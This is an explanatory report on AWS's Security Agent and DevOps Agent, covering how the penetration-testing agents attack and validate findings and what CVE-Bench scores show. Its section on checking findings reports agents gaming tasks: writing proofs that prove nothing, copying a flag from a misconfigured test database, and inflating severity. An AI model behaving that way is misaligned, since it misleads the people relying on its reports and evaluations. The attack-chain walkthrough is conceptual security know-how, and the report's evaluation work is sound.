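# AWS Security Agent and AWS DevOps Agent: How They Work and What Is Known of Their Results

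## What AWS released, and the terms needed to follow it

On March 31, 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, moved two AI agents from preview, or trial release, to general availability (GA), which means any customer can use them. Both had been in preview since December 2025. AWS Security Agent does penetration testing, which means attacking an application at its owner's request to find weaknesses before a criminal does. AWS DevOps Agent investigates failures in running software and proposes repairs. ("DevOps" joins "development" and "operations", and refers to having the same teams write software and keep it running.) AWS (2026) offered Security Agent's penetration testing in six of its regions, which are clusters of data centers: Northern Virginia, Oregon, Ireland, Frankfurt, Sydney and Tokyo. DevOps Agent started in the same six.

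An agent here is a language model that has tools and a goal, and chooses its own next steps until it meets the goal or someone stops it. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent investigating why a checkout page is failing can query a log, use the result to choose its next query, and continue for dozens of steps.

AWS sells the two products as "frontier agents", which Amazon defines as agents that work out for themselves how to reach a goal, can run many tasks at once, and can operate for hours or days without intervention. This is a marketing category, and products don't have to pass any outside test to qualify. The term is easy to confuse with "frontier model", the industry's term for the most capable current AI models. Customers limit what an agent may see and reach by setting up a container called an agent space for each application or team.

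### Penetration tests and scanners

A penetration test is an authorized attack on a system to find and prove weaknesses. The tester first agrees with the owner on what may be attacked. The tester then surveys what the application exposes, such as its pages, login forms and the interfaces (APIs) that other programs call, and afterward tries to break in. The owner receives a list of findings, each a weakness with evidence and a severity rating.

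Skilled testers also look for attack chains, in which several weaknesses used in sequence do more harm than any one of them could alone. For example, an attacker may get into an administrator's account by collecting user names from an error message that reveals them, then guessing passwords on a login form that allows unlimited attempts.

Automated scanners do part of this work at much lower cost. Static application security testing (SAST) reads source code without running it. A SAST tool might flag a line that puts a visitor's text straight into a database command, but it often cannot determine whether a filter elsewhere in the live system already blocks the attack. Dynamic application security testing (DAST) probes the running application from outside, typically by sending malformed input and checking the responses for signs of a vulnerability.

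A DAST tool can easily miss a flaw that produces a normal response. Suppose a customer changes the number at the end of an invoice's web address and gets somebody else's invoice. The server returns a well-formed page with no error, so a tester has to know that invoices are private to recognize the problem.

Security professionals call this a business logic flaw, and AWS cites such flaws as part of its case for using a language model. Amazon, which sells Security Agent, published one customer's account of such a flaw in its December 2025 announcement. Andres Ruiz, an engineer at the photo-hosting company SmugMug, credited the agent with catching a business logic bug that exposed information improperly. He thought no existing tool would have caught it and that probably only a human tester could have.

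Reports from scanners and testers use two shared standards. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities. The catalog mostly covers flaws in published products, including the open-source libraries that other programs depend on. A mistake in a company's own private code normally has no CVE, so a scanner that only compares component versions with the catalog will not find it.

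The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The score reflects factors such as whether an attacker can reach the vulnerability over a network, whether the attack needs a login, and how much damage it does. The base score doesn't account for what the vulnerability exposes at a particular business, so Security Agent reports an application-specific severity rating alongside the CVSS score. It also provides steps to reproduce the attack and a suggested fix.

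Human penetration testing is expensive because an expert has to learn each application before attacking it. According to SiliconANGLE's *AWS pushes to automate application monitoring and penetration testing with AI agents* (2026), even the largest enterprises have managed to test only perhaps 10% of their most critical applications, perhaps once a year. The article gives no source for the figure, so it is best taken as a rough picture of industry practice. If a company changes its software every week but tests it once a year, most of those changes go live without a penetration test. AWS offers testing on demand, which it says takes hours instead of weeks.

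### Incidents and the engineer on call

DevOps Agent deals with incidents, which are unplanned failures or slowdowns of a running service. Most incidents don't involve an attacker. Companies that run online services keep an engineer on call to respond to alarms at any hour.

The engineer starts with triage, which means judging how serious the problem is and whether the alarms share a cause. The engineer then looks at the telemetry, the data that a running system records about itself. It consists of metrics (numbers over time, such as the share of requests that fail), logs (the messages that programs write as they run) and traces (the path of a single request through the system's components). The engineer compares this data with recent changes to the code and settings, guesses at a cause, checks the guess, and often has to reject it and try another.

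The aim is to find the root cause, which is the fault or change that set off the incident. For example, the symptom may be a checkout page that never loads, while the root cause is a permission that someone changed in another service an hour earlier. Engineers sometimes act before they know the root cause. If the trouble began just after a new release, they may undo the release first and work out the reason later.

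This is slow in a large company because there are so many places to look. Jason Eckhart, an engineer at United Airlines, says in a testimonial published by AWS that the airline has more than 500 AWS accounts and 20,000 Lambda functions (small programs that run only when something calls them). It had several monitoring tools doing the same job in different domains, which left gaps during troubleshooting. According to Prem Kumar Dhayalan, a single customer login at the bank Capital One involves hundreds of components managed by many different teams, and each of those teams has to investigate when something breaks.

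The usual measure is MTTR, which AWS expands as "mean time to resolution", the average time from the start of an incident to its repair. If three incidents in a month last 20 minutes, 40 minutes and 5 hours, the MTTR is 2 hours, though none of them lasted close to that. One very long outage can dominate the average, so a month without one can look like an improvement even if typical repairs are no faster.

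MTTR also covers several stages, from detection through diagnosis to repair, so a tool that halves diagnosis time does not halve MTTR unless the other stages shrink as well. Companies measure it from different starting points, some from the first alert and others from when the service began to fail. These issues affect how to interpret AWS's claim that preview customers resolved incidents three to five times faster.

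### From preview to general availability

AWS introduced both agents on December 2, 2025 at re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas. A third frontier agent, the Kiro autonomous agent, which writes software, went into preview with them. AWS (2025) already promised in its notice that DevOps Agent would work across "AWS, multicloud, and hybrid environments", although it listed the investigation of Microsoft Azure and on-premises systems as new in March.

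In the preview, Security Agent reviewed design documents before anyone wrote code, scanned pull requests (proposed changes to code) against the customer's own security rules, and ran penetration tests. Only the penetration testing became generally available in March, although AWS also announced on its news blog, without qualification, that Security Agent was generally available.

Code review stayed in preview. AWS's *Document history* for Security Agent lists a review of entire code repositories as entering preview on May 12, and AWS still called the product's code scanning a preview in June. The status of design review is less clear. The same history, which runs to August 2026, records no general release for it but doesn't state its status.

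All of DevOps Agent left preview. Its documentation dates the release to March 30, a day before the public notice. SiliconANGLE reported that AWS would start charging for DevOps Agent on April 10 and that AWS had not said when it would start charging for Security Agent. AWS's notice offered new Security Agent customers a two-month free trial.

### New names

On June 17, 2026, AWS launched AWS Continuum, a larger platform that includes Security Agent (AWS, 2026). Continuum takes in security findings, identifies which ones matter and works toward fixing them. Security Agent's two main functions became Continuum penetration testing and Continuum code scanning. Continuum also offers threat modeling in preview, which uses design documents or source code to identify how an attacker might harm a system. AWS had first introduced threat modeling under the Security Agent name on June 8.

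Alongside these, AWS opened a separate service, Continuum for code vulnerabilities, to customers who requested access. Judging by its position on the AWS news blog, the service became generally available in the second half of October. It is not a renamed Security Agent, and results reported for one do not apply to the other. AWS was still using the old name in August, two months after the move, when it announced new features of "AWS Security Agent" in its user guide.

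AWS renamed DevOps Agent to AWS Ops Agent around the start of December 2026. The November roundup was still titled "This Month in AWS DevOps Agent", but the December 2 entries in the product's *Document history* refer to AWS Ops Agent. The change thus fell in the week of re:Invent 2026 (November 30 to December 4). The product page describes Ops Agent as the "next evolution" of DevOps Agent, "expanding beyond incident response".

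That expansion had been under way for months. In June AWS added reviews of code changes before release, and custom agents that customers define for routine tasks. In August it documented directed actions, which let the agent make changes that an operator asks for. By mid-November the documentation listed ten regions beyond the original six, including one reserved for US government work. AWS also gave notice in November that it would discontinue release testing, a feature from June that tested web applications automatically, on December 1.

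The December 2 entries cover three main additions:

- Specialists are agents managed by AWS that take over questions in one domain, such as networking or cloud spending.
- Constellations link the agent spaces of different teams, so that one investigation can cross from one team's systems to another's.
- Mitigation plans can now run in stages from the chat window.

Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) does not list Ops Agent or Continuum among its announcements. It leads with a new AI model, new chips and a service for limiting what agents can do.

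The parts of the two products had the following status by early December, according to AWS's current Continuum page and the Ops Agent pages and documentation. "Gated" means customers must ask for access.

| Product | Part | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Continuum | Penetration testing (formerly Security Agent) | Generally available |
| AWS Continuum | Code vulnerabilities | Generally available |
| AWS Continuum | Software supply chain | Preview |
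| AWS Continuum | Agents; threats; web app | Gated preview |
| AWS Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) | Incident investigation, prevention advice, chat | Generally available |
| AWS Ops Agent | Code Change Risk Analysis | Preview as of November 17 |
| AWS Ops Agent | Networking and FinOps (cloud spending) specialists | Preview |

The Continuum page no longer has separate entries for code scanning, threat modeling and design review. It lists finding risks in architecture and code only as a use for the platform as a whole.

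### The models behind the agents

AWS's product pages and release notes do not name the language models that run either agent. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) reports that DevOps Agent runs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for operating agents, but the platform does not determine which model an agent uses. According to AWS's *What's new* page for DevOps Agent, chat users have been able to choose between Smart, Balanced and Fast tiers since July 30, but the page does not name the models in each tier. AWS says Continuum's code vulnerabilities service uses "multiple frontier models", each where it performs best, but does not list them.

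The silence affects how the performance figures should be read, because AWS can replace a product's model without changing its name. A success rate from the 2025 preview may have been measured on a rather different system from the one a customer switches on in December 2026.

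## How the Security Agent explores and attacks an application

Tamer Alkhouli and four colleagues at AWS described the design of Security Agent's penetration testing in a post on the company's security blog in February 2026, a month before general availability. They call it a multi-agent system, in which several language-model agents each do a narrow job. The system signs in to the application, scans it, works through a preset list of attacks, writes new attacks based on what it has found, and checks the results. The post describes the preview version, but AWS gives much the same order of stages in separate guidance on security testing, and logs from a run in May are consistent with it.

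### What the customer supplies

A test needs the address of a running web application on a domain that the customer has proved it owns. Most other inputs are optional. According to AWS's *Create a penetration test*, the customer can exclude particular paths, such as a page that deletes accounts. The customer can also list outside services, such as a login provider or a payment company, that the agent may visit but not attack.

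Without test accounts, the agent can test only public pages and APIs, according to AWS's *Provide authentication credentials for penetration testing*. Accounts with different roles are more useful than a single account because the agent can compare what each role can do. If it has both a customer's login and an administrator's, it can see which requests only the administrator should be able to make, then try them as the customer.

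AWS has given inconsistent advice about supplying the agent with privileged accounts. In its March 31 launch post, AWS recommended supplying them for administrative functions, but on its credentials page it tells customers to avoid administrative accounts.

Security professionals call a test "white-box" if the tester has the application's source code and "black-box" if not. *I ran AWS Security Agent's full pipeline on my personal project* (2026) describes a developer's test of a quiz application with about 3,500 lines of code and 22 API endpoints, the addresses at which a program accepts requests. The developer had deliberately left a dummy administrator password in the repository. Security Agent's review of pull requests never flagged it, because the file was not part of any proposed change. The penetration test was white-box, so it could read the whole repository, and it reported the password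 as its only critical finding.

Documents fill in what the code leaves out. AWS lists four kinds:

- API descriptions list the endpoints and the input each one expects, so the agent does not have to find them by trial and error.
- Architecture documents show which services depend on each other, and so where one break-in might lead to another.
- Product requirements explain what each feature is for and who should use it.
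- Threat models point to the areas where the owner already expects trouble.

The requirements matter most for business logic flaws like the invoice example in the previous section. AWS says in the launch post that code and documents "considerably" improve accuracy, but it doesn't compare tests of the same application with and without them.

### Signing in

Each run begins with what AWS's *Quickstart* calls a preflight phase, in which the service sets up its logs, checks that the target is reachable and prepares the testing environment. If a check fails, the run stops.

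The agent then has to log in. Login pages vary, so a language model operates a browser, finds the page and works out where the name and password go. AWS combines this with "deterministic mechanisms", which means ordinary code that does the same thing every time. The post doesn't say which steps each one handles. Ordinary code is well suited to one-time codes, because an authenticator app calculates them from a stored secret and the current time. If the customer supplies that secret, the agent generates the codes itself.

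The system also has to stay logged in for the later stages. Customers with unusual login pages can write out the steps in plain language. After a successful login, the agent saves the steps it took and reuses them in later runs, unless the customer turns this off.

The Security Agent does not support every login method. In August 2026 AWS added support for codes and links sent by email, but it still lists text messages, push notifications and hardware keys as unsupported. The launch post includes OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, among the logins the agent can handle, but the credentials page lists it as unsupported.

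A test can fail if the agent cannot log in. The agent's first run on the quiz application failed after two and a half hours because the developer had not listed Amazon's login service, Cognito, among the addresses the agent could visit. The agent kept trying to log in until it ran out of time. The second run completed after the address was added.

### Baseline scanning

Next, several scanners run in parallel. A network scanner sends automated requests to the application, records the traffic and picks out endpoints that may be vulnerable. If the customer has connected a repository, a code scanner reads the source code and writes descriptions of it for later stages to use. AWS mentions other specialized scanners but does not name them.

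These scanners do roughly what the SAST and DAST tools of the previous section do, but their output is mainly a starting point for other agents, which try to exploit the suspected weaknesses. With a stand-alone scanner, a person has to decide which of them are real.

Customers can see this order on the progress screen, which in the preview listed preflight, static analysis, penetration test and finalizing (Takakuni, 2025, *AWS Security Agent that automates penetration testing/security review has been released!*). Reading code can take up a good part of the run. In the successful test of the quiz application, the code scanner accounted for 16 of 78 recorded actions, more than any other category.

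According to the security FAQ in AWS's user guide, the agent also tries to use the application normally before attacking it. This helps it find pages and gives it examples of ordinary behavior, such as a normal purchase, to compare with suspicious behavior.

### Preset tasks for each type of weakness

The attacks start with what AWS calls managed execution. The system works through tasks that AWS wrote in advance for each major type of risk, so every application gets the same basic checklist regardless of the model's assessment. AWS says its testing starts from the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web application risks from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project.

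The user guide documents 13 risk types that a customer can include or exclude. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Risk types | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input that runs as code | SQL injection, command injection, code injection, server-side template injection, cross-site scripting | Text from a visitor runs as instructions in the database, the operating system, the application, its page templates or another visitor's browser |
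| Identity and permission | Insecure direct object reference, privilege escalation, JSON Web Token vulnerabilities | A user opens someone else's records, gains extra rights or exploits weak handling of the token that proves who they are |
| Files | Arbitrary file upload, path traversal, local file inclusion | The application accepts a harmful file, or opens one that should be out of reach |
| Requests and references | Server-side request forgery, XML external entity | An attacker gets the server to fetch something for them, such as data from an internal system |

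The flaw in the invoice example is called an "insecure direct object reference." AWS's main example below involves cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker places a script, or small program, in a web page and other people's browsers run it.

The agent can report risks outside the list of 13. AWS's *CreatePentest* reference page, for customers who set up tests from their own software, lists 28 codes for risk types, including business logic, default passwords, cryptography and the catch-alls "other" and "unknown". The quiz application's 17 findings included business logic flaws and default credentials, neither of which is among the 13. AWS says in the user guide that findings can also come from following leads across several categories.

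A test run by an outside user supports AWS's account of the preset tasks. In *AWS Security Agent のペネトレーションテスト実行ログを CloudWatch Logs で確認してみた*, a post on the blog of the Japanese consultancy Classmethod, いわさ (Iwasa, 2026) examined the logs of a test on Juice Shop, a practice application that OWASP makes vulnerable on purpose. The test ran for just under an hour before Iwasa stopped it, and produced 27 logs. Fifteen belonged to the 13 documented risk types, with two each for cross-site scripting and code injection. The other 12 came from a crawler that maps the application's pages, two scanners, two set-up steps and seven tasks that checked results.

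### Tasks written during the test

A fixed checklist cannot include attacks that depend on how one particular application works. AWS handles these in a second stage called guided exploration, which uses the endpoints found so far, the code scanner's descriptions, and the findings that have already passed validation (AWS's check that a weakness is real).

A model first writes a test plan, looking for parts of the application that no task has explored and for weaknesses that might combine into a chain. Software then assigns the tasks and manages their execution. The tasks can change as the application responds.

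Suppose the code scanner describes a function that exports customer records, and an earlier task has shown that ordinary users can read each other's profiles. Neither fact is on a preset list. A model given both facts could write a task to test whether an ordinary user can export everyone's records.

This stage depends heavily on the earlier ones. If the scanners miss an endpoint and the documents don't mention it, the model is unlikely to write a task for it. A false finding that passes validation could also misdirect later tasks, which is probably one reason the system validates findings during the test as well as for the final report.

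Customers cannot approve the plan in advance. AWS says there is no way to preview what the agent will do, because the plan depends on what it discovers. Customers can follow the logs while the test runs and stop it if it goes off course.

### The worker agents

Managed execution and guided exploration both pass their tasks to what AWS calls "swarm worker agents". AWS configures each worker for a specific type of risk. Workers can write and run code, use a fuzzer (a tool that sends large numbers of unusual inputs) and search the US National Vulnerability Database for known vulnerabilities (CVEs). They also have tools for particular weaknesses. Each task has a time limit, so a stuck worker doesn't run forever.

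In the Juice Shop logs, each task had its own agent, and the agents ran in parallel. An agent would write a command or a short program, run it, read the result and decide what to do next. The task on insecure direct object references took 27 of these rounds, privilege escalation took 63 and path traversal took 121.

To learn the application's structure, the privilege escalation worker first extracted 33 endpoint paths from a script that the site sends to every visitor's browser. It then logged in as an administrator and registered an ordinary customer account for comparison. It eventually reported a way for a stranger to create an account with administrator rights. The same worker also reported an insecure direct object reference, so a worker can report weaknesses outside its specialty.

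However, Juice Shop is an easier test than most companies' private applications, because its flaws and default passwords are public and a model may have seen them in training. いわさ could not tell from the logs where the agent got the administrator's password.

At the end of its task, a worker fills in a structured report. In these logs, the report contained the type of risk, a name and description, the evidence, the affected endpoint, the web request used in the attack, and the part of that request that carried the attack. The result is still only a candidate, and other parts of the system have to confirm it before the customer sees it as a finding.

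### AWS's example of an attack chain

AWS's main argument for this design is that agents can connect weaknesses that look unimportant on their own. Its launch post gives an example of a three-step chain.

If an application doesn't filter scripts out of visitors' comments, an attacker can post a comment containing a script, which the application stores. When an administrator opens the page, the script runs in the administrator's browser and sends the attacker the session cookie, a small piece of data that shows the server who is logged in. AWS gives this flaw, called stored cross-site scripting, a CVSS score of 6.1, which is medium severity.

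The attacker hijacks the administrator's session by sending the stolen cookie with their own requests. The server then treats the attacker as the administrator without asking for a password. AWS gives this step no score because no tool would report it as a vulnerability.

The administrator's area has a troubleshooting page that displays the application's settings, including the user name and password for the production database. The attacker uses these credentials to connect to the database and copy the customers' personal data. AWS scores this step at 9.8, which is critical.

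A SAST tool might flag the comment field, but it analyzes code, so it cannot detect a stolen session. It would not flag the configuration page, because the code does what its developers intended. A DAST tool that browses as an ordinary user never reaches the administrator's area. Monitoring software records valid requests from a valid session. At best, the security team gets one medium-severity item in a list of hundreds, behind more urgent ones.

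According to AWS, the missing information was in the product requirements document, which showed that the developers had meant the page for legitimate troubleshooting and had assumed the login system would keep everyone else out. The comment flaw makes that assumption false. The agent links the steps, tests each one and reports the chain as a single critical vulnerability.

The scores illustrate why rating each step alone fails. AWS's CVSS breakdown for each finding includes the access an attacker needs beforehand and whether another user has to do something. The comment flaw scores lower because somebody must open the page and because a script in a browser does limited direct damage. The configuration page should also score lower, because only an administrator can open it. Under CVSS 3.1, which the quiz application's report used, a flaw that requires administrator rights cannot score above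 9.1. AWS's score of 9.8 therefore makes sense only if the attacker already has a way around the login, which the comment flaw provides. A scanner that rated the page separately would have no basis for this assumption.

This illustration comes from AWS, which presents the three steps as findings its agent detected but names no customer or application and publishes no logs. The chain also depends on several mistakes at once. A common cookie setting, HttpOnly, stops scripts from reading the session cookie, and many companies block outside connections to their databases. A DAST tool with an administrator's login could reach the configuration page but might not recognize the danger.

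AWS also doesn't explain who opens the comment during the test. The script does nothing until an administrator views the page, and a test environment may have no administrators using it. The agent could both post the comment and view it if it had an administrator's account, but AWS's credentials page advises against using that type of account.

### Depth, breadth and what a test can miss

Looking for chains also takes a lot of computing time. Each test has a limited amount, so the system has to decide whether to keep working on a promising lead or try somewhere new.

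If an agent can make only 200 attempts on an application with 50 endpoints, spreading them evenly gives each endpoint four, too few to expose a flaw that takes ten. Making 20 attempts per endpoint would be enough to expose such a flaw, but would leave 40 endpoints untested. Real applications are harder still, because each endpoint could have several types of weakness. The quiz application's 22 endpoints and the 13 documented risk types make 286 combinations, not counting chains.

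AWS describes the same problem in terms of two search strategies. A depth-first search follows one lead as far as it goes and can waste much of the budget on a dead end. A breadth-first search tries a little of everything and is unlikely to find flaws that need several different approaches. In the example above, an agent that searched only breadth-first might record the comment flaw as medium and move on.

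AWS combines preset tasks, which give every risk type some attention, with guided exploration, which can then pursue the most promising leads. It describes finding a more efficient method that adapts to different vulnerabilities and applications as "an open research question".

Independent research also points toward a mixed design. *AWE* (2026) presents a system of specialized agents with built-in knowledge of particular web vulnerabilities and compares it with MAPTA, a general-purpose system. The specialists were accurate on the vulnerabilities they targeted and much more efficient, while MAPTA's flexibility helped it achieve broader coverage. The paper proposes combining specialists with higher-level agents that plan multi-step attacks, which is close to what AWS describes. It offers less support for AWS's use of a fixed checklist for breadth, since broad coverage in its comparison came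 from flexibility. The result supports AWS's general design, but the paper doesn't test Security Agent.

Customers can influence the trade-off by choosing which risk types to include. Each one adds tasks to the run, according to AWS's *Pricing and billing*, so leaving some out saves time but leaves those risks untested. AWS (2026) added another control in August, a limit on task-hours, which are the hours of agent work added up across parallel tasks. When a test reaches the limit, it stops and keeps its findings so far.

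A short list of findings from such a test could mean that the application is secure or that the agent ran out of time. In the Juice Shop run, for example, the log for SQL injection, one of the best-known web vulnerabilities, was empty, probably because the author stopped the run before that task began. Classmethod's *Kiro CLI のヘッドレスモードで OWASP Juice Shop CTF 18 問を並列バッチ実行してみた* (2026) gives the result of the earlier run as 21 of Juice Shop's 173 challenges, or about 12%, in 55 minutes. That figure is a poor guide to what a complete run would find.

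Even in a complete run, the agent "is not guaranteed to discover and test all critical applications and endpoints", according to the AWS user guide, because its behavior is partly random. Two runs with identical settings can take different routes and produce different findings. AWS suggests running a test several times and combining the results, which multiplies the cost.

The quiz application's developer saw something similar in Security Agent's design review. The first review found no problems. The developer then added two custom rules and reran the review on the same documents. This time the agent reported a problem, unrelated to the new rules, with how passwords and other secrets were handled.

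The Security Agent's web application lists the endpoints the agent discovered and the actions it took. A team with a full list of its software's endpoints can compare the two to find any that the agent never visited. It is much harder to tell whether the agent tested the endpoints it did visit thoroughly enough.

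## How the Security Agent checks its findings, and what its benchmark scores mean

A worker agent's report is only a candidate finding. AWS says it doesn't pass these reports straight to the customer because language models can produce findings that sound right but are wrong. Most of the steps after the attack stage exist to deal with this problem.

### Why language models report weaknesses that do not exist

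A language model learns to produce plausible text, and its training data includes many vulnerability reports. It can therefore write a convincing report, with the usual name for the flaw and the usual description of the damage, whether or not the flaw exists.

Agents also misread an application's responses. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reported logging in with a default password because the server had answered "200 OK". That code only means that the server handled the request. The login had failed, and the server had redirected the agent to the login page, which loaded normally. A person using a browser would have seen the login form again and immediately recognized the failure.

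An agent told to find weaknesses also has no obvious stopping point if there are none. The security companies Wiz and Irregular gave agents hacking challenges in which finding a hidden code word, or flag, proved success. Their report, *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, notes that agents without such a signal tend to produce more false positives and exaggerate minor findings.

Asking the agent for proof has limited value because the agent also writes the proof. *AnyPoC* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received a mix of true and false bug reports. For each report, the agent had to write a proof of concept (a small program that demonstrates the bug) or declare the task impossible. About half of the programs from ordinary agents did not work or proved nothing. The paper attributes this to agents gaming the task by writing something that looked like a proof.

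Having more models read the report does not necessarily help either. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) used teams of agents to look for flaws in widely used software, including the encryption library OpenSSL. Ten reviewing agents all confirmed a flaw in OpenSSL that would have helped an attacker decrypt messages, but another agent compiled and tested the library and found that the flaw did not exist. One possible reason for such agreement is that the report under review can bias the model judging it, as *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns. After the false OpenSSL finding, Agarwal made a real test compulsory. Across all the projects, the process rejected about 79% of some 171 candidate flaws.

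False reports burden the people who receive them. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that readers treat fluent writing as a sign of credibility, which used to be reasonable. According to Agarwal, the open-source project curl closed its bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting flaws, after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In *AI pentesting in 2026*, a survey by a vendor of testing tools, users of AI penetration testing tools named false or invented findings as their biggest frustration in 51 of 156 responses.

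### How the system tests a candidate finding

The first check is a deterministic validator, an ordinary program that applies a fixed test without using the model's judgment, so the same evidence always produces the same result. AWS does not describe its validators individually. For server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server send a request the attacker chose, a validator could create a one-time web address and check whether the customer's server requests it.

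Fixed tests can be too narrow, though. An early version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark AWS uses, counted one type of database attack as successful if a "sleep" command, which tells the database to pause, appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran the command. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found this could inflate agents' scores by 32.5%. Agents sometimes find such gaps on their own. In one of the challenges from Wiz Research and Irregular, an agent ran out of ways to attack the website, found a badly configured database that was part of the test setup, and copied the flag from it.

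AWS addresses this with a second kind of check, which it calls assertion-based validation. Security experts describe in ordinary language what a genuine attack of a given type has to demonstrate, and the agent must supply explicit, structured proof. AWS considers this much harder to get around than a narrow fixed test. It publishes no examples, but for the invoice flaw described earlier, an assertion might require proof that the invoice belongs to another customer and that the account requesting it has no right to see it, neither of which a "200 OK" would prove. AWS doesn't explain how the system decides whether the proof is good enough. If a model decides, some of the original problem returns, although checking specific requirements is easier than judging whether a report seems right.

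For types of risk that do not allow a fixed test, the system independently replays the steps in the finding, according to the AWS user guide. The February post describes specialized agents that try to carry out the attack themselves, which is the kind of check that settled the OpenSSL case.

Replay is good at catching findings whose steps fail when repeated, but less good at catching those whose steps succeed without revealing a security problem. For example, an agent might report that strangers can download a company's price list. The download will work on every replay, even if the company published the list on purpose. The second agent needs information about the application's purpose to judge such a finding, so the customer's documents probably matter as much here as during the attack.

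A language model assigns a CVSS severity score to each finding that passes these checks. An inflated score can still waste a team's time, even when the flaw is real. Inflation seems to be common, since agents that Agarwal had challenge the severity scores of nine findings lowered eight of them.

Finally, the system reports findings in which it has high or medium confidence and hides unverified ones by default. This makes the report shorter and more credible, but some of the hidden findings may be real. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) gives an idea of this risk through an experiment in which an AI agent sorted true alerts from false ones in the output of code scanners. The agent dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. It dismissed only about 1% of SQL injection flaws, which leave an obvious trail in the code, but a much larger share of the less obvious types.

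That agent was judging alerts about code, whereas Security Agent can attack a running application, so the 22% does not carry over. Security Agent still faces the same trade-off. Some attacks are "blind", meaning they work without producing a response the attacker can see. AWS acknowledges that its agent could not confirm some blind attacks in its benchmark without outside help. A real flaw of this type could easily end up among the hidden, unverified findings, so a team testing an important application has good reason to look at them.

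### Scripts and sandboxes

Since May 22, AWS has provided verification scripts that repeat the attack behind each confirmed finding (AWS, 2026). Teams previously had to follow written steps by hand. Now they can download the script, fill in details that AWS has removed, such as passwords, and run it against their own system, then run it again after a repair.

AWS advises customers to review these scripts, run them in a test environment and apply professional judgment to the result. Review is worthwhile because the system that made the finding also writes the script, and a script can print a success message on weak evidence, much like the empty proofs in *AnyPoC*. It helps to check what the script counts as a successful attack.

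On June 17, AWS added a separate check to the code scanner. According to AWS (2026), the scanner now tests suspected flaws in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can do no harm, and returns evidence of how an attacker could exploit them.

A sandbox still lacks some of the infrastructure around the live application. Nolan's *AWS Security Agent* describes a trial at CodeLink, a software company and AWS partner, in which the code scanner could not detect protections outside the code, such as rules on the gateway that receives requests before the application does. The team checked eight code findings against its actual infrastructure and judged seven genuine. Similarly, an attack that works in a sandbox could fail against a live system with a well-configured gateway.

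Customers can also correct the agent by marking a finding as a false positive or adding context, which AWS says makes later tests more relevant.

### What CVE-Bench measures

AWS's scores for Security Agent come from CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of 40 web applications with known critical vulnerabilities (CVSS scores of at least 9.0). Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built it from CVEs published between May 1 and June 14, 2024, keeping those they could reproduce in free, open-source web applications. Twelve of the applications manage website content, many of them as WordPress plugins, and seven are AI tools. Others include online shops and a mail server. Setting up each application and reproducing its attack took 5 to 24 hours of human work.

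The agent receives the application's address and a list of eight goals, and needs to achieve only one:

- make the site stop responding
- read files on the server
- create a file on the server
- read a secret table in the database
- change data in the database
- log in as the administrator
- give an ordinary user more rights
- make the server send a request to a forbidden address.

A grading program runs alongside each application. It checks, for example, whether a particular file has appeared on the server or whether the contents of a database table have changed.

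In the benchmark's "one-day" setting, the agent gets the published description of the vulnerability. In the "zero-day" setting, it gets no description and has to find a way in by itself. The best agent in the original paper, running OpenAI's GPT-4o with five attempts per application, had a success rate of 25% in the one-day setting and 13% in the zero-day setting.

Scores have risen quickly since then, and a score above 90% no longer sets a product apart. Fan and colleagues report 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 tasks from the first version of the benchmark. That result is not strictly comparable with AWS's, because AWS used version 2.0, which corrected faults in the original grader.

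The benchmark does not measure how often an agent raises false alarms. All 40 applications have a critical flaw, so the benchmark never tests an agent on a secure one. An agent that reported 50 invented findings along with one working attack would get full marks.

The agent also needs only one way in to succeed. In one test that Zhu and colleagues describe, the agent never found the listed vulnerability in a payroll program but broke in through an easier one in the login form, which counted as a success. A customer paying for a penetration test wants to know about the other vulnerabilities as well. Every flaw in the benchmark comes from a published product with a CVE, so the benchmark gives little information about finding business logic flaws in private code, which AWS presents as Security Agent's specialty.

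### AWS's three scores

AWS reported three results in February. It gives percentages, which convert to whole applications as follows.

| Setting | Score | Applications exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions, with a grader to query after each action | 92.5% | 37 of 40 |
| No explicit instructions and no grader | 80% | 32 of 40 |
| A model whose training data ends before the first release of CVE-Bench | 65% | 26 of 40 |

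In the first setting, AWS gave the agent "capture-the-flag" instructions, named after a type of hacking contest, which state what counts as winning. After each tool use, the agent could also ask the grader whether it had succeeded, so it knew to keep going after a failed attempt and found out when a blind attack had worked. This setting measures how well the agent can carry out attacks when it can reliably check whether they worked.

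Customers' applications do not come with a grader. In the second setting, the agent also had none and had to judge success from what it could observe, which AWS says better reflects real conditions. It succeeded on five fewer applications than in the first setting. AWS removed the instructions and the grader together, so the result does not show how much each change contributed to the drop.

The third test deals with memory. While reviewing the agent's work, AWS noticed that it recognized some vulnerabilities from its training. In one log, the agent identified a WordPress plugin called HT Mega and recalled a known flaw in it, including the CVE number and the part of the plugin at fault. It then checked whether the site met the conditions for the attack, without needing to discover the flaw itself.

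Human testers also look up known vulnerabilities, and this is accepted practice. An agent that remembers CVEs is useful to a company that runs an outdated WordPress plugin, but code that a company wrote itself has no published CVEs for the agent to recall. AWS therefore repeated the test with a model whose training data ends before CVE-Bench came out, and the score fell by another six applications.

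The 15-point drop to 65% may reflect a less capable model as well as the loss of help from memory. A model with an earlier cutoff is usually older, and older models tend to be worse at discovering flaws even when memory is no help. AWS names neither model, so outsiders cannot estimate how much of the drop comes from lower ability.

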